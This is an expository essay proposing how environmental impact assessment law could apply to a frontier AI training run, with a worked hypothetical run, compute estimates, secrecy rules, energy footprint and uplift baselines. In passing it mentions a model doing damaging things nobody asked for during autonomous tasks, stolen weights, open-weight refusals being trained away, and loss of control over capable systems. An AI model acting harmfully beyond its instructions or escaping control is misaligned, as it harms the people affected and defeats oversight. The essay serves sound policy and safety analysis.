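# Environmental impact assessment applied to a frontier AI training run

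## The parts of an impact assessment and the stages of a training run

An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a study of the likely effects of a proposed activity, usually something large and physical such as a dam, a motorway or a paper mill. The developer, called the proponent, normally writes the study or pays for it, and a public authority must consider it before granting or refusing a permit. The authority can still approve a project that the study predicts will do serious harm.

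Environmental impact assessment (EIA) began in the United States. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to write a "detailed statement" before any major action that would significantly affect the human environment, covering the expected effects, the unavoidable harms, and the alternatives. Other countries adopted the practice, and in 1991 governments meeting in Espoo, Finland, agreed a treaty on projects whose effects cross a border. It entered into force in 1997. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) administers the treaty. Its guide for the public, *The right to have your voice heard*, defines EIA as a process of "identifying, predicting, evaluating and mitigating" effects before anyone makes major decisions or commitments.

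The guide works through an invented case in which a country called Fantasia wants to build a hydroelectric barrage on a river just inside its border. The barrage would raise the water over farmland upstream in Arcadia, so Arcadia objects. Fantasia refuses to build nothing, because its people will no longer put up with power cuts, but its experts come up with a bypass channel that lets part of the river flow around the barrage. The project goes ahead with the channel, and the water still rises, but much less.

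States outside the Espoo treaty also have a duty to assess. The International Court of Justice, in *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), held that general international law may now be taken to require an EIA where a proposed industrial activity risks significant harm across a border, in particular to a shared resource. The Court left the content of the EIA to each state's own law. It required only that the state complete the EIA before the project begins and that monitoring follow once operations start.

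### What the report must contain

For the content, then, one has to go to the treaties. Article 4 of UNECE's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017), the amended text of the Espoo treaty, makes the items in its Appendix II compulsory as a minimum. There are nine:

- (a) a description of the proposed activity and its purpose;
- (b) a description, where appropriate, of reasonable alternatives, for example in location or technology, and of the no-action alternative, which is the option of not going ahead;
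- (c) a description of the environment that the activity and its alternatives would significantly affect;
- (d) the potential impact of the activity and its alternatives, with an estimate of how significant it is;
- (e) mitigation measures, meaning steps to keep the harm to a minimum;
- (f) the predictive methods, the assumptions beneath them and the data;
- (g) gaps in knowledge and uncertainties met along the way;
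- (h) where appropriate, an outline of monitoring and management programmes, and any plans for analysis after the project;
- (i) a non-technical summary, with maps or graphs as appropriate.

A newer list, for the high seas and the deep seabed, is in Article 33(2) of the agreement on marine biological diversity beyond national jurisdiction (the BBNJ Agreement), which states adopted at the United Nations (2023). Eight of the nine items in the Espoo list, written three decades earlier for activities that affect neighbouring countries, reappear in slightly different words: the description of the activity, the alternatives, the surroundings (now a "baseline assessment"), the impacts, the mitigation, the uncertainties, the follow-up and the plain summary.

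Each list also has useful items the other lacks. Only Espoo requires the predictive methods and assumptions, without which an outsider can hardly check the forecast, and the no-action alternative. The BBNJ list adds an account of the public consultation and the results of scoping, the early step at which the parties decide which effects and alternatives the study will examine. It also adds cumulative impacts, the combined effect of many activities or of one kind of activity repeated. A fleet that trawls a seabed every year may do a lot of damage even if a single trawler does little, and much the same could be true of a series of training runs.

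The BBNJ Agreement's screening rule also bears on AI. A state must screen a planned activity, meaning take a first and shorter look at it, when the activity may have more than a minor or transitory effect or when its effects are "unknown or poorly understood". Poor understanding alone is not enough to require a full assessment, which needs reasonable grounds for believing that the activity may cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes to the marine environment.

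Both treaties allow some information to stay secret. Espoo leaves national laws on commercial secrecy and national security untouched, and the United Nations text lets a state withhold proprietary information if the public documents indicate the redaction. People would dispute these exceptions far more often for a training run than for a motorway, because the choice of data and methods is among the most valuable things a developer owns.

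### How a training run works

A frontier AI model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out more or less random, and the model at first produces gibberish. A training run is the computation that sets the weights to useful values. The developer, meaning the company or body that proposes and carries out the run, writes the procedure and chooses the data. It does not choose the weights one by one, and it can't simply read them afterwards to find out what the model can do.

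Pretraining is the first stage and usually the longest. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. If it gave probability p to the piece that actually came next, the penalty is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and rises steeply as p falls toward zero. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. It repeats this over trillions of pieces of text, on thousands of chips, for weeks or months. Predicting the next line of a proof or a computer program is easier for a model that has learned some mathematics or programming, so the model develops abilities that nobody programmed into it.

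Developers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it performs, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The hypothetical example run in the following sections uses about 10^26 FLOP.

A pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training turns it into something people can use. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or another program scores the attempt, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score might come from human ratings or from whether a piece of code passes its tests. Developers also use this stage to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests and to work through long tasks with little supervision.

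Throughout the run, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at that moment. Engineers need them so that they don't lose a month's work to a hardware failure. Checkpoints are also useful to an assessor, because each one is a working model that somebody can test while training continues.

Once the model is usable, the developer's own staff typically start using it to write code and do research, including research on the next model, sometimes well before the public hears of it. The developer may then release the model by keeping the weights on its own computers and letting customers send requests to it, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download (open weights). The choice matters because whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by training away its refusals. Weights are also easy to carry, since a trillion of them at two bytes each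 take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk.

A training run involves more than one decision. A regulator could step in before pretraining, before post-training, before internal use and before release, and would know more each time. Environmental law assumes one main decision before a project starts, but it also provides for later review. Under the BBNJ Agreement, if an activity causes harm not foreseen in the assessment, the state that authorised it must review its decision and require new measures or halt the activity, as appropriate. A bad test result at a checkpoint could trigger the same kind of review.

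### The two side by side

No state is known to require an environmental impact assessment of an AI model, although some AI laws call for developers to produce documents that overlap with one. The pairing below is therefore a proposal. It matches each part that the two treaties require with its closest equivalent in a training run.

| Part of the assessment | Treaty list | Counterpart for a training run |
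|---|---|---|
| Description of the activity | Both | Planned compute, data, training methods, schedule and security, and what the model is for |
| Alternatives | Both; no-action alternative in Espoo only | A smaller run, another architecture or training method, a narrower release, or no run |
| Baseline | Both | What people can already do with existing models and other tools, and how good the defences are |
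| Impacts | Both; significance in Espoo, cumulative impacts in BBNJ | What the new model would add for attackers and for ordinary users; harm from theft and from the model's own behaviour |
| Mitigation | Both | Training against dangerous behaviour, limits on access, protection of the weights, monitoring of use |
| Predictive methods and assumptions | Espoo | Forecasts from smaller models, tests on earlier models, assumptions about who would attack and how |
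| Uncertainties and gaps | Both | Abilities that no test covers; behaviour in situations unlike the tests |
| Monitoring and follow-up | Both | Tests at checkpoints, results that would pause the run, incident reports after release |
| Scoping | BBNJ | Which harms the study examines, which it leaves out, and why |
| Public consultation | BBNJ | Comments from outside researchers, other governments and people exposed to the risks |
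| Non-technical summary | Both | An account that a legislator could follow |

Neither list has a separate entry for residual risk, the risk that remains after mitigation. Readers have to work it out from the impacts and the mitigation together, which is often manageable for a paper mill. For a model, residual risk may well be the number people most want, and one that nobody can supply.

Some of the pairs fit better than others, mainly because a factory and a model do harm in different ways. A factory does harm mostly through what it emits. In the *Pulp Mills* case, Argentina and Uruguay disagreed about how the river would carry and dilute the mill's effluent. Argentina had a three-dimensional model of the current and a year of sonar readings at various depths, while the mill company had relied on a two-dimensional model. Both sides still knew what kind of question they were disputing, because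 anything that reached the fish had to travel through the water.

Training also causes emissions, because the chips draw a great deal of electricity, and it may need water for cooling. An ordinary EIA of the data centre can deal with both. The harms specific to the model come later and by other routes. Someone may use it to break into a hospital's computers, a thief may copy the weights and run them without safeguards, or the model may do something damaging that nobody asked for while working on its own on a long task. In the first two cases the damage depends on other people's choices, so an assessor can't predict it with a physical model, as they could for pollution in a river. Shutting down the developer, unlike shutting down a mill, also does little to stop the harm, because a stolen copy of the model still works after the developer has gone bankrupt. Within environmental law, the closer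 comparison is perhaps the release of a new organism, which can also spread and can't be recalled.

The Espoo Convention's definitions fit AI harms poorly. "Impact" means an effect on the environment, including human health and safety, so an attack on a hospital might just qualify. Social and economic effects count only where they result from changes to the environment, which seems to exclude job losses and fraud. "Transboundary impact" is narrower, covering only impacts that have their "physical origin" at least partly in another party's territory and are "not exclusively of a global nature". For a cyberattack, it is unclear whether the physical origin is the data centre where the model learned to write the code or the flat where someone typed the request. The definition covers a blackout in one neighbouring country but arguably not a catastrophe that affects all countries alike, so it fits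 the largest feared harms worst.

Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, describes how the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts such rules, faced a version of this problem long before AI. An early draft tied a state's liability to the "physical consequences" of activities on its territory. In 1996 the Commission's rapporteur considered adding harm to the global commons, but harm with no measurable physical effect on people, property or resources within some state's jurisdiction was hard to fit into the rules. Much of what people fear from AI would eventually have physical effects, so this history does not rule out applying impact assessment to a model. It does suggest that doing so would require rewriting the definitions as well as adding "AI training" to the list of activities.

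### Whether states already have a duty to act

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already requires states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, though they don't claim that extinction is likely. They reason that experts disagree about the probability but generally accept that it is above zero, and that a loss of control over a very capable system might be impossible to reverse. To this they apply the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off preventive measures when the possible harm is grave and irreversible. They hold that this is a general principle of international law and that it now covers any existential risk to humanity. They combine it with the human right to life, which obliges states both to refrain from killing people and to protect them from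 threats, including those from private companies' activities. They turn to law because they see developers and countries as caught in a race that none can leave on its own.

The argument depends on whether the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and so applies to AI as readily as to fisheries. If it is only a part of environmental law, applying it to AI requires a further reason. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the principle's exact legal contours "remain debated".

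Recent developments partly help them. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on climate change, which the international lawyer Jutta Brunnée analyses in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025). The Court treated the precautionary approach as integral to states' duty of due diligence in preventing significant environmental harm. A state that disregards "plausible indications" of serious or irreversible harm breaches that duty, and may do so even if no harm follows. The duty also covers harm that does not pass directly from one country to another, which removes one of the obstacles in the Espoo text.

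A month later the Institute of International Law went further on the point that matters most for AI. In its resolution *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025), it counts "a low probability of disastrous impacts" as a risk and asks states to assess an activity before permitting it if there are plausible indications of harm. The Institute is a learned society and its resolutions are not binding. Brunnée was also one of the two rapporteurs, so the blog post and the resolution are not fully independent support. More importantly, the Court and the Institute were both writing about the environment. The Institute defines it as natural elements such as water, air, soil, fauna and flora, and limits its rules to the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. Neither text makes precaution a free-standing principle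 that would apply to software.

Even in environmental law, precaution has sometimes achieved less than its supporters hoped. Payne (2010), in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, reports that Argentina invoked it to make Uruguay prove that the mill was harmless. The Court refused to shift the burden of proof and required Argentina to substantiate its own claims. Uruguay also argued that a state need not assess "remote or purely speculative risks", and opponents of AI regulation make almost the same complaint. The trade group Chamber of Progress said that a proposed Californian law would force developers into "speculative fiction" about machines run amok. Druzin and colleagues answer that precaution is meant for cases like this, in which scientists disagree about whether there is a threat at all.

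They also address an older objection, that precaution is paralysing because every course of action carries some risk, including regulation and doing nothing. Slowing AI development, for example, might delay medical advances. They reply that the benefits do not justify delaying regulation when the consequences could be catastrophic, which will persuade mainly those who already take the threat seriously. The objection is weaker against an impact assessment than against a ban, since an honest account of the no-action alternative would have to include any medical benefits forgone. But their argument does not support impact assessment in particular. If they are right, states must regulate, but a state could try to meet that duty through licensing, liability rules or an outright prohibition, without requiring a developer to provide the nine items in Appendix II.

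## Describing the proposed training run

The first of the nine items on the Espoo list is a description of the proposed activity and its purpose. The later chapters of an assessment all depend on it. In UNECE's invented case, Arcadia can work out which of its fields the barrage would flood only if Fantasia has stated how high the water will stand. If the builders then add two metres, the flood forecast no longer holds, and Arcadia can show this by comparing the structure with the description. Outsiders should likewise be able to see which facts about a training run each prediction relies on, and to notice when one of those facts has changed.

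### What goes into it

The description of a training run needs roughly ten entries. The first is the purpose, which states what the developer wants the model to do and for whom. It should leave the size of the run open, because a purpose such as "to train a model with 10^26 FLOP" rules out runs of any other size before the alternatives are compared.

The description should then give the training compute and the architecture, or design of the network, including how many weights it has and how many it uses at a time. For the data, it should give the amount, the sources, what the developer has filtered out, and how much of the text came from earlier models. The post-training plan matters at least as much, because reinforcement learning makes a model better at whatever it practises. Two copies of the same pretrained model would end up quite different if one were trained for a month to find software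 flaws and the other to fill in tax returns.

The description should also list the tools the model will have and how far it may work alone, such as whether it can run code or spend money and how long it can go on before a person checks on it. It should also state how much computation the model may use on a single task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared 289 programming and hacking tasks in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* and found that tasks that take people longer also need more text from the model. A test that caps the model's output can therefore understate what the model can do.

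The remaining entries are the timetable, the site and its security, the planned internal use and release, and what will happen to the weights after the model is retired. Lawyers have not settled whether the project to be assessed is the training or the later deployment, so a prudent description covers both. The weights are easy to forget because a retired model, unlike a retired dam, is just a file on a disk, but someone who stole that file could still run the model.

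### The example run

The example run is invented, though its size is realistic. Let N be the number of active parameters, which are the weights the model uses to process any one piece of text, and let D be the number of tokens, the short pieces into which software cuts the training text. The usual estimate of pretraining compute is

C = 6ND.

The 6 comes from counting operations. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per active weight, which makes 2. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards costs about twice as much, which adds 4. With 4×10^11 active parameters and 4.2×10^13 tokens,

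C = 6 × (4×10^11) × (4.2×10^13) ≈ 1.01×10^26 FLOP.

If each chip does 4×10^14 useful operations per second, fifty thousand chips do 2×10^19 per second and finish the run in about 5 million seconds, or 58 days. That rate per chip is well below what manufacturers advertise, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

The example assumes another 3×10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, bringing the planned total to about 1.3×10^26 FLOP. Reinforcement learning would take 17 days at the same rate, and probably longer in practice, because the model has to generate its attempts token by token, which chips do less efficiently.

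Real developers rarely publish such numbers, so the example can only be compared with guesses. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters, slightly more than in the example.

The table fills in the ten entries. Its last column gives the outer limits that the developer promises not to cross.

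| Entry | Plan for the example run | Outer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A general assistant for office work, programming and research | A new description for any other use |
| Compute | 1.0×10^26 FLOP in pretraining, 3×10^25 in post-training | 1.2×10^26 and 5×10^25 |
| Architecture | 4×10^11 active parameters out of 2×10^12 | No increase in either number |
| Data | 4.2×10^13 tokens of web text, books, code and text from earlier models | 5×10^13 tokens, no other kinds of data |
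| Post-training | Examples of good answers, then reinforcement learning on programming, mathematics and office tasks | No practice at breaking into computers |
| Tools and autonomy | Web search and running code, for up to a day without a human check | No access to the developer's own training systems |
| Timetable | 58 days of pretraining, six weeks of post-training, four weeks of tests | At least four weeks of tests |
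| Site and security | 50,000 chips in one data centre | Weights stored only at sites the regulator has inspected |
| Internal use and release | Staff first, then customers through the developer's own servers | No publication of the weights |
| Fate of the weights | Offline storage for five years after withdrawal, then deletion | No sale or transfer |

### What developers would file

Two proposals from 2024 describe paperwork of roughly this kind. (EU law also obliges developers to document some of the same facts.)

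*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an American approval scheme modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. A developer would first report how much compute it planned to use. If the total for pretraining and fine-tuning exceeded 10^26 FLOP, the developer would have to apply to a new regulator for permission to train. The application would have five parts: model details, including data and planned deployment; a training timeline; estimates of the model's capabilities at successive checkpoints; safety measures; and site security.

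The checkpoint estimates are the most useful idea in the scheme. The developer predicts test scores at several points in the run, gives a range for each, and defends the predictions with data. When a result falls outside its range, the developer has to revise the later estimates. The regulator's board could stop the training if, a third of the way through (around day 19 of the example run), the model already matched the best in the world and looked likely to improve a good deal more. Developers have a reason to guess honestly, because guessing too high means paying for security they don't need and guessing too low risks a pause.

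In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that developers at first only notify the government of a planned run. Later they would submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case, the kind of structured argument that nuclear plants need to show they are acceptably safe. The assessment would cover the expected capabilities and risks, information security and plans for testing. In time the regulator might have to approve the run in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.

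Belfield also suggests a way to detect developers who lie about compute. Auditors could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in large data centres. A chip that failed to reply in time might be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor would learn nothing else about its work. This is probably the closest anyone will get to measuring the size of a training run directly.

Belfield's path would be easier to introduce because developers already assess risks when they plan a run. The application in *Certified Safe* is much closer to a real project description. But none of its five parts covers what the model is for or whether another project would serve the same purpose, and an impact assessment would need both.

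### Plans that change

Developers would object that nobody can describe a training run accurately in advance, because the plan could change within a couple of months. Engineers restart from an earlier checkpoint when something goes wrong, or drop a dataset that turns out to be bad. They may also switch to a better training method that appears halfway through.

Builders have the same trouble, since a company that wants to build an offshore wind farm often doesn't know which turbines it will buy until after it has permission. Planning law in England and Wales deals with this through the "Rochdale envelope", named after court cases in 1999 and 2000 about a business park in Rochdale. The Planning Inspectorate's *Nationally Significant Infrastructure Projects* (2018) explains the method. The applicant sets limits for anything undecided, such as the largest number of turbines and the greatest height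 of a blade tip, and assesses the version within those limits that would do the most harm. The permission then covers any version of the project, provided it stays within the limits. The Planning Inspectorate's *Nationally significant infrastructure projects* (2026) replaced this note in July 2026, but the method comes from the court judgments.

For the example run, the assessor would study the effects of a model trained with 1.7×10^26 FLOP, the sum of the two compute limits, even though the developer plans to use 1.3×10^26. The developer could then restart the run or add 8×10^12 tokens of the same kinds of text without a new assessment, but it would need one if it decided in week nine to train the model on hacking exercises.

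The worst value of an entry is sometimes the smallest. Four weeks of testing, for example, is a minimum, and less would be worse. A model with fewer active parameters but the same abilities might also be more dangerous if stolen, because it would be cheaper to run. The Inspectorate's examples include minimum as well as maximum sizes, and IEMA's *QMark*, an article from a professional body for environmental assessors, discusses the minimums in particular.

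An applicant could abuse this flexibility by setting the limits so wide that they cover anything. The judge in the Rochdale case foresaw this and held that flexibility does not excuse an inadequate description. The authority must be satisfied that it has "full knowledge" of the likely significant effects, and if the description is too loose, it can demand more detail or refuse consent. IEMA's *EIA coordinators and Rochdale Envelope* adds that the limits must not be so wide that they in effect describe more than one scheme. "A model of up to 10^28 FLOP, for any purpose" would be too loose to give the authority full knowledge of the effects, and would in effect describe more than one scheme.

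The envelope suits turbines better than models, though. A taller turbine is visible from further away, but nobody has an equally good rule for how harm grows with tokens. A developer might also find a training method that produces a much more capable model without changing any number in the table. One remedy is to limit results as well as inputs, by adding the score ranges from *Certified Safe* to the envelope. The developer would then have to return to the regulator if a checkpoint did better than the assessment had assumed, much as a wind farm might have to meet a noise limit whatever turbines it bought.

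### Compute as a guide to ability

A limit on results would matter less if compute still predicted ability fairly well. When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, and more pretraining reliably gave a stronger model. Since then, developers have come to rely heavily on other methods, such as training on model-generated text and long reinforcement learning for reasoning. Epoch AI points out that regulations often don't count the compute these methods use.

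Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a different measure, pretraining loss. This is the average −log p penalty on text, so a lower loss means that the model predicts text better. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to an OpenAI proposal that developers use loss to set common limits on how fast they advance. Loss is better than compute in one way, because it accounts for improvements in pretraining methods. But the developer measures it before reinforcement learning, so it can't reflect anything the model learns afterwards.

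Training after pretraining can make a large difference to a model's ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, and o3 had much more training in reasoning. The companies measure loss on different texts and the test settings varied, so small gaps may mean little, but the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is not small. Kaplan also warns that limiting only pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may bring its own risks.

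Training compute has turned out to be a worse indicator of capability than many people had expected. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that were the most capable at the time, and backslashN notes that this includes post-training. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. McCandlish says that a threshold of 10^26 can miss capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June. The recommendation is somewhat easier to trust because it would probably burden Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which Anthropic believes train less efficiently.

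A developer could easily bring the example run under the old threshold. Training on 4.1×10^13 tokens instead of 4.2×10^13 would reduce its pretraining compute to 9.8×10^25. A rule that counted only pretraining would then exempt the run, although probably nobody could detect the difference in ability. *Certified Safe* would still include it, because its threshold also counts post-training and the total is well above 10^26. The scheme also lets the regulator include smaller runs with novel designs. This is a sensible precaution, but it depends on the regulator hearing about them.

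Belfield defends regulating by compute on the grounds that regulators have little else to use. Regulating by a model's capabilities would be more direct, but people often discover those only after training, when someone may already have stolen the model. That is a good argument for using compute to decide which runs need an assessment. Belfield also acknowledges that the proposals assume progress will keep depending largely on compute, and that "significant algorithmic improvements" would make them much less compelling. By the end of 2026, such improvements appear to have happened, at least in part.

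Compute is still worth including in a project description as a measure of the activity's size. Unlike most of the other entries, it is something an auditor can check, using the number of chips and the days they ran. It would be a mistake to predict harm from compute without also considering the data and the post-training plan.

### Trade secrets

Those two entries are also the ones a developer would most want to withhold. The secrecy exception in Article 2(8) of the Espoo Convention doesn't require anyone to show where information has been withheld. The BBNJ Agreement is better because it requires redactions to be marked, so readers at least know where information is missing.

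Something like the BBNJ rule is already in use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up research inside the company. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It could also publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

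Although the marking worked, readers still can't check the reasoning. They have to trust METR, which is much better than trusting Anthropic, but an impact assessment is supposed to let the public and other governments judge for themselves. *Certified Safe* would at least have the developer give the regulator everything and mark what it considers proprietary. The public version could then use ranges, such as "between 1×10^26 and 2×10^26 FLOP".

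Developers may also be keeping more secret than they need to. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that they could publish the training compute of every model immediately. A total in FLOP reveals the scale of a run but very little about how to repeat it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepted that publishing the company's loss figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where it stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). McCandlish said much the same about Anthropic's compute.

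Details of site security should stay out of the public version even if no competitor would profit from them, because they would help a thief. Foreign governments pose a harder problem, because the Espoo Convention entitles the affected country to the documentation, and for a frontier model that country may be home to the developer's main rival. Marked redactions don't solve this problem, and perhaps only an inspector whom both governments trust could.

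### Power, water and the building

An ordinary assessor would find the physical footprint easiest to describe. If each chip in the example run draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, then 50,000 chips draw 70 megawatts and use about 98 gigawatt-hours in 58 days. This would emit about 39,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, but only about 5,000 tonnes on a very clean grid that emits 50 grams, so the choice of site matters a lot. Post-training and chip manufacture would add to both totals.

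*Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) presents a life-cycle analysis of Mistral Large 2, which the French developer Mistral AI carried out with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency ADEME. Two other consultancies reviewed the analysis. It reports 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and 281,000 cubic metres of water, including the manufacture of the hardware as well as the electricity. Mistral calls this the footprint of training but also gives it as the position "after 18 months of usage", so it is unclear how much of the total comes from training alone. The company describes the study as a first approximation, partly because nobody has a reliable inventory of what goes into making the chips.

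Mistral also estimates that generating a typical 400-token answer emits 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent. A service that gave a billion such answers a day would emit another 20,400 tonnes in about eighteen days. An assessment that stopped at the end of training could leave out most of a popular model's emissions.

The model needs its own assessment for two reasons, even though planning authorities can deal with all of this when they consider the data centre. First, a developer may rent chips in a building that someone else got permission for and built years earlier. Second, one building can hold many runs. The 50,000 chips of the example could complete six runs of that size in a year, and these would look identical in an assessment of the building because they would use the same power and water, even if the first produced a tax assistant and the sixth a model that can break into a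 hospital's computers. *Certified Safe* proposes certifying the data centre for how well it resists theft and, separately, the model for whether it is safe to deploy.

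## The baseline against which a new model is measured

The baseline is the set of conditions against which an assessor measures a project's effects. For Fantasia's barrage it would consist mostly of measurements, such as the river's height in each season, how often Arcadia's fields already flood, and which fish live in the river. It should also include trends. If the water was already falling by a centimetre a year, an assessor who leaves that out will wrongly attribute that fall to the barrage.

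The no-action alternative is a forecast of what would happen if Fantasia built nothing. It would include things nobody could learn from studying the river, such as longer power cuts and households buying diesel generators. It is easily confused with the baseline because both leave the project out, and the EU's directive on environmental assessment, as amended in 2014, puts the current state and its likely evolution without the project under one heading. Keeping them separate makes errors easier to trace, because Arcadia can check the baseline with a gauge, while a dispute over the no-action alternative is mostly about how people will behave.

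For a training run, the baseline would record what people can do with existing models and other tools just before training starts, and how fast that has been changing. The no-action alternative would forecast how the developer's chips would be used instead, what its customers would do, and whether a rival would train a similar model anyway.

### What takes the place of the river

Most of the harm from a model comes from what other people do with it, so the assessor has to describe those people and the obstacles they face. This description covers the abilities of available models, the resources of likely attackers, the state of defences, and how well institutions could respond to an attack.

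How far a model's abilities are available to criminals depends partly on how it was released. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Customers get the model with safeguards, so a baseline that assumed every criminal could use its full ability would be too high. Reflection AI's model Beam refuses or steers away from 88.9% of harmful requests, according to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), but its weights are public, so the assessor should assume that someone will download it and train those refusals away. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which by the 6ND formula comes to about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, or a thirtieth of the compute used in the example run's pretraining.

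The baseline also depends on who the attacker is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from a model than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Experts mostly gain speed. An average over all three groups would hide any larger gain among people with some university biology.

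Better defences can turn a predicted rise in successful attacks into a fall. Suppose that attackers make 100 attempts a year on hospitals, 16 of them are technically sound, and defences stop half of those, so 8 get through. A new model then raises the number of sound attempts to 22, but over the same period hospitals get better at installing security patches, and defences come to stop three quarters of them. Now 5.5 get through. An assessor who had recorded only the abilities of models would have predicted 11. The improvement in defences belongs in the baseline only if it would have happened without the project. If the hospitals used the new model to find their security flaws, the assessor should count the resulting improvement as a benefit of the project.

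Institutional capacity includes how soon a health agency would notice an unusual outbreak and how long a hospital could run without its computers. This capacity changes slowly, so it is probably the easiest part of the baseline to keep up to date.

### One model, three amounts of uplift

Uplift is the increase in what a person or group can do with a model, compared with a stated baseline. Suppose a novice succeeds at a dangerous task 10% of the time with ordinary tools, 16% with the models now available, and 22% with the new model. The table adds a projection, which assumes the success rate with available models has been rising by half a percentage point a month. The example run takes 128 days from the start of pretraining to the end of testing, so by then other developers' models would have raised the 16% to about 18%.

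| Baseline | Success rate without the new model | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools, as at a fixed past date | 10% | 12 points |
| Models available today | 16% | 6 points |
| Projected trend at release | 18% | 4 points |

All three figures are correct, and a developer who could choose among them after seeing the results would presumably choose the last.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, uses a fixed past date as its baseline for biology. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, relative to unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before releasing it. The 2021 baseline still seems to be in force. OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach in May. It promised changes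 in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but it does not appear to have published a replacement, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still used the High and Critical levels in November.

The same document also uses other baselines. For AI that speeds up AI research, the baseline is how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024. For hacking, a model counts as High if it removes "existing bottlenecks". The document doesn't date those bottlenecks, so the threshold can drift as they disappear.

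A fixed baseline date lets developers compare models released years apart, and it prevents anyone from making a dangerous ability look normal by waiting. However, laboratory kits and online videos have improved since 2021, and a strict comparison with that year would attribute those improvements to the model. Google DeepMind avoids some of this problem by measuring against a baseline without generative AI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). An experimenter can then give all participants the same modern laboratory and withhold only the AI from the control group.

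What people usually call marginal risk is measured against the models available today. The idea goes back to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), in which Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues complained that warnings about open weights rarely compared them with closed models or a search engine. They proposed that an assessor identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, show what risk the model adds, ask how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and state the uncertainties. They found that the research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models.

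Marginal risk is useful because it measures what a decision changes. If anyone can already find a piece of information in a library, blocking a model that repeats it gives up some benefit without protecting anyone.

Later writers have made the idea more exact, but they don't all use "marginal" in the same way. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, ask experimenters to fix the type of participant, the kind of attack, the baseline and the size of effect that counts before anyone sees a result. They define uplift as the "marginal increase" over public tools alone. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) similarly uses "marginal uplift" for what trials measure when they compare people with and without a model. In the table above, the marginal uplift in this sense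 would be 12 points, but a developer who counts rival models among the existing tools would put it at 6, so readers have to find out what the control group was allowed to use.

OpenAI's framework also applies marginal risk to safeguards. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that the release has happened, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The last condition is easier to meet because the rival's release has already raised the overall risk.

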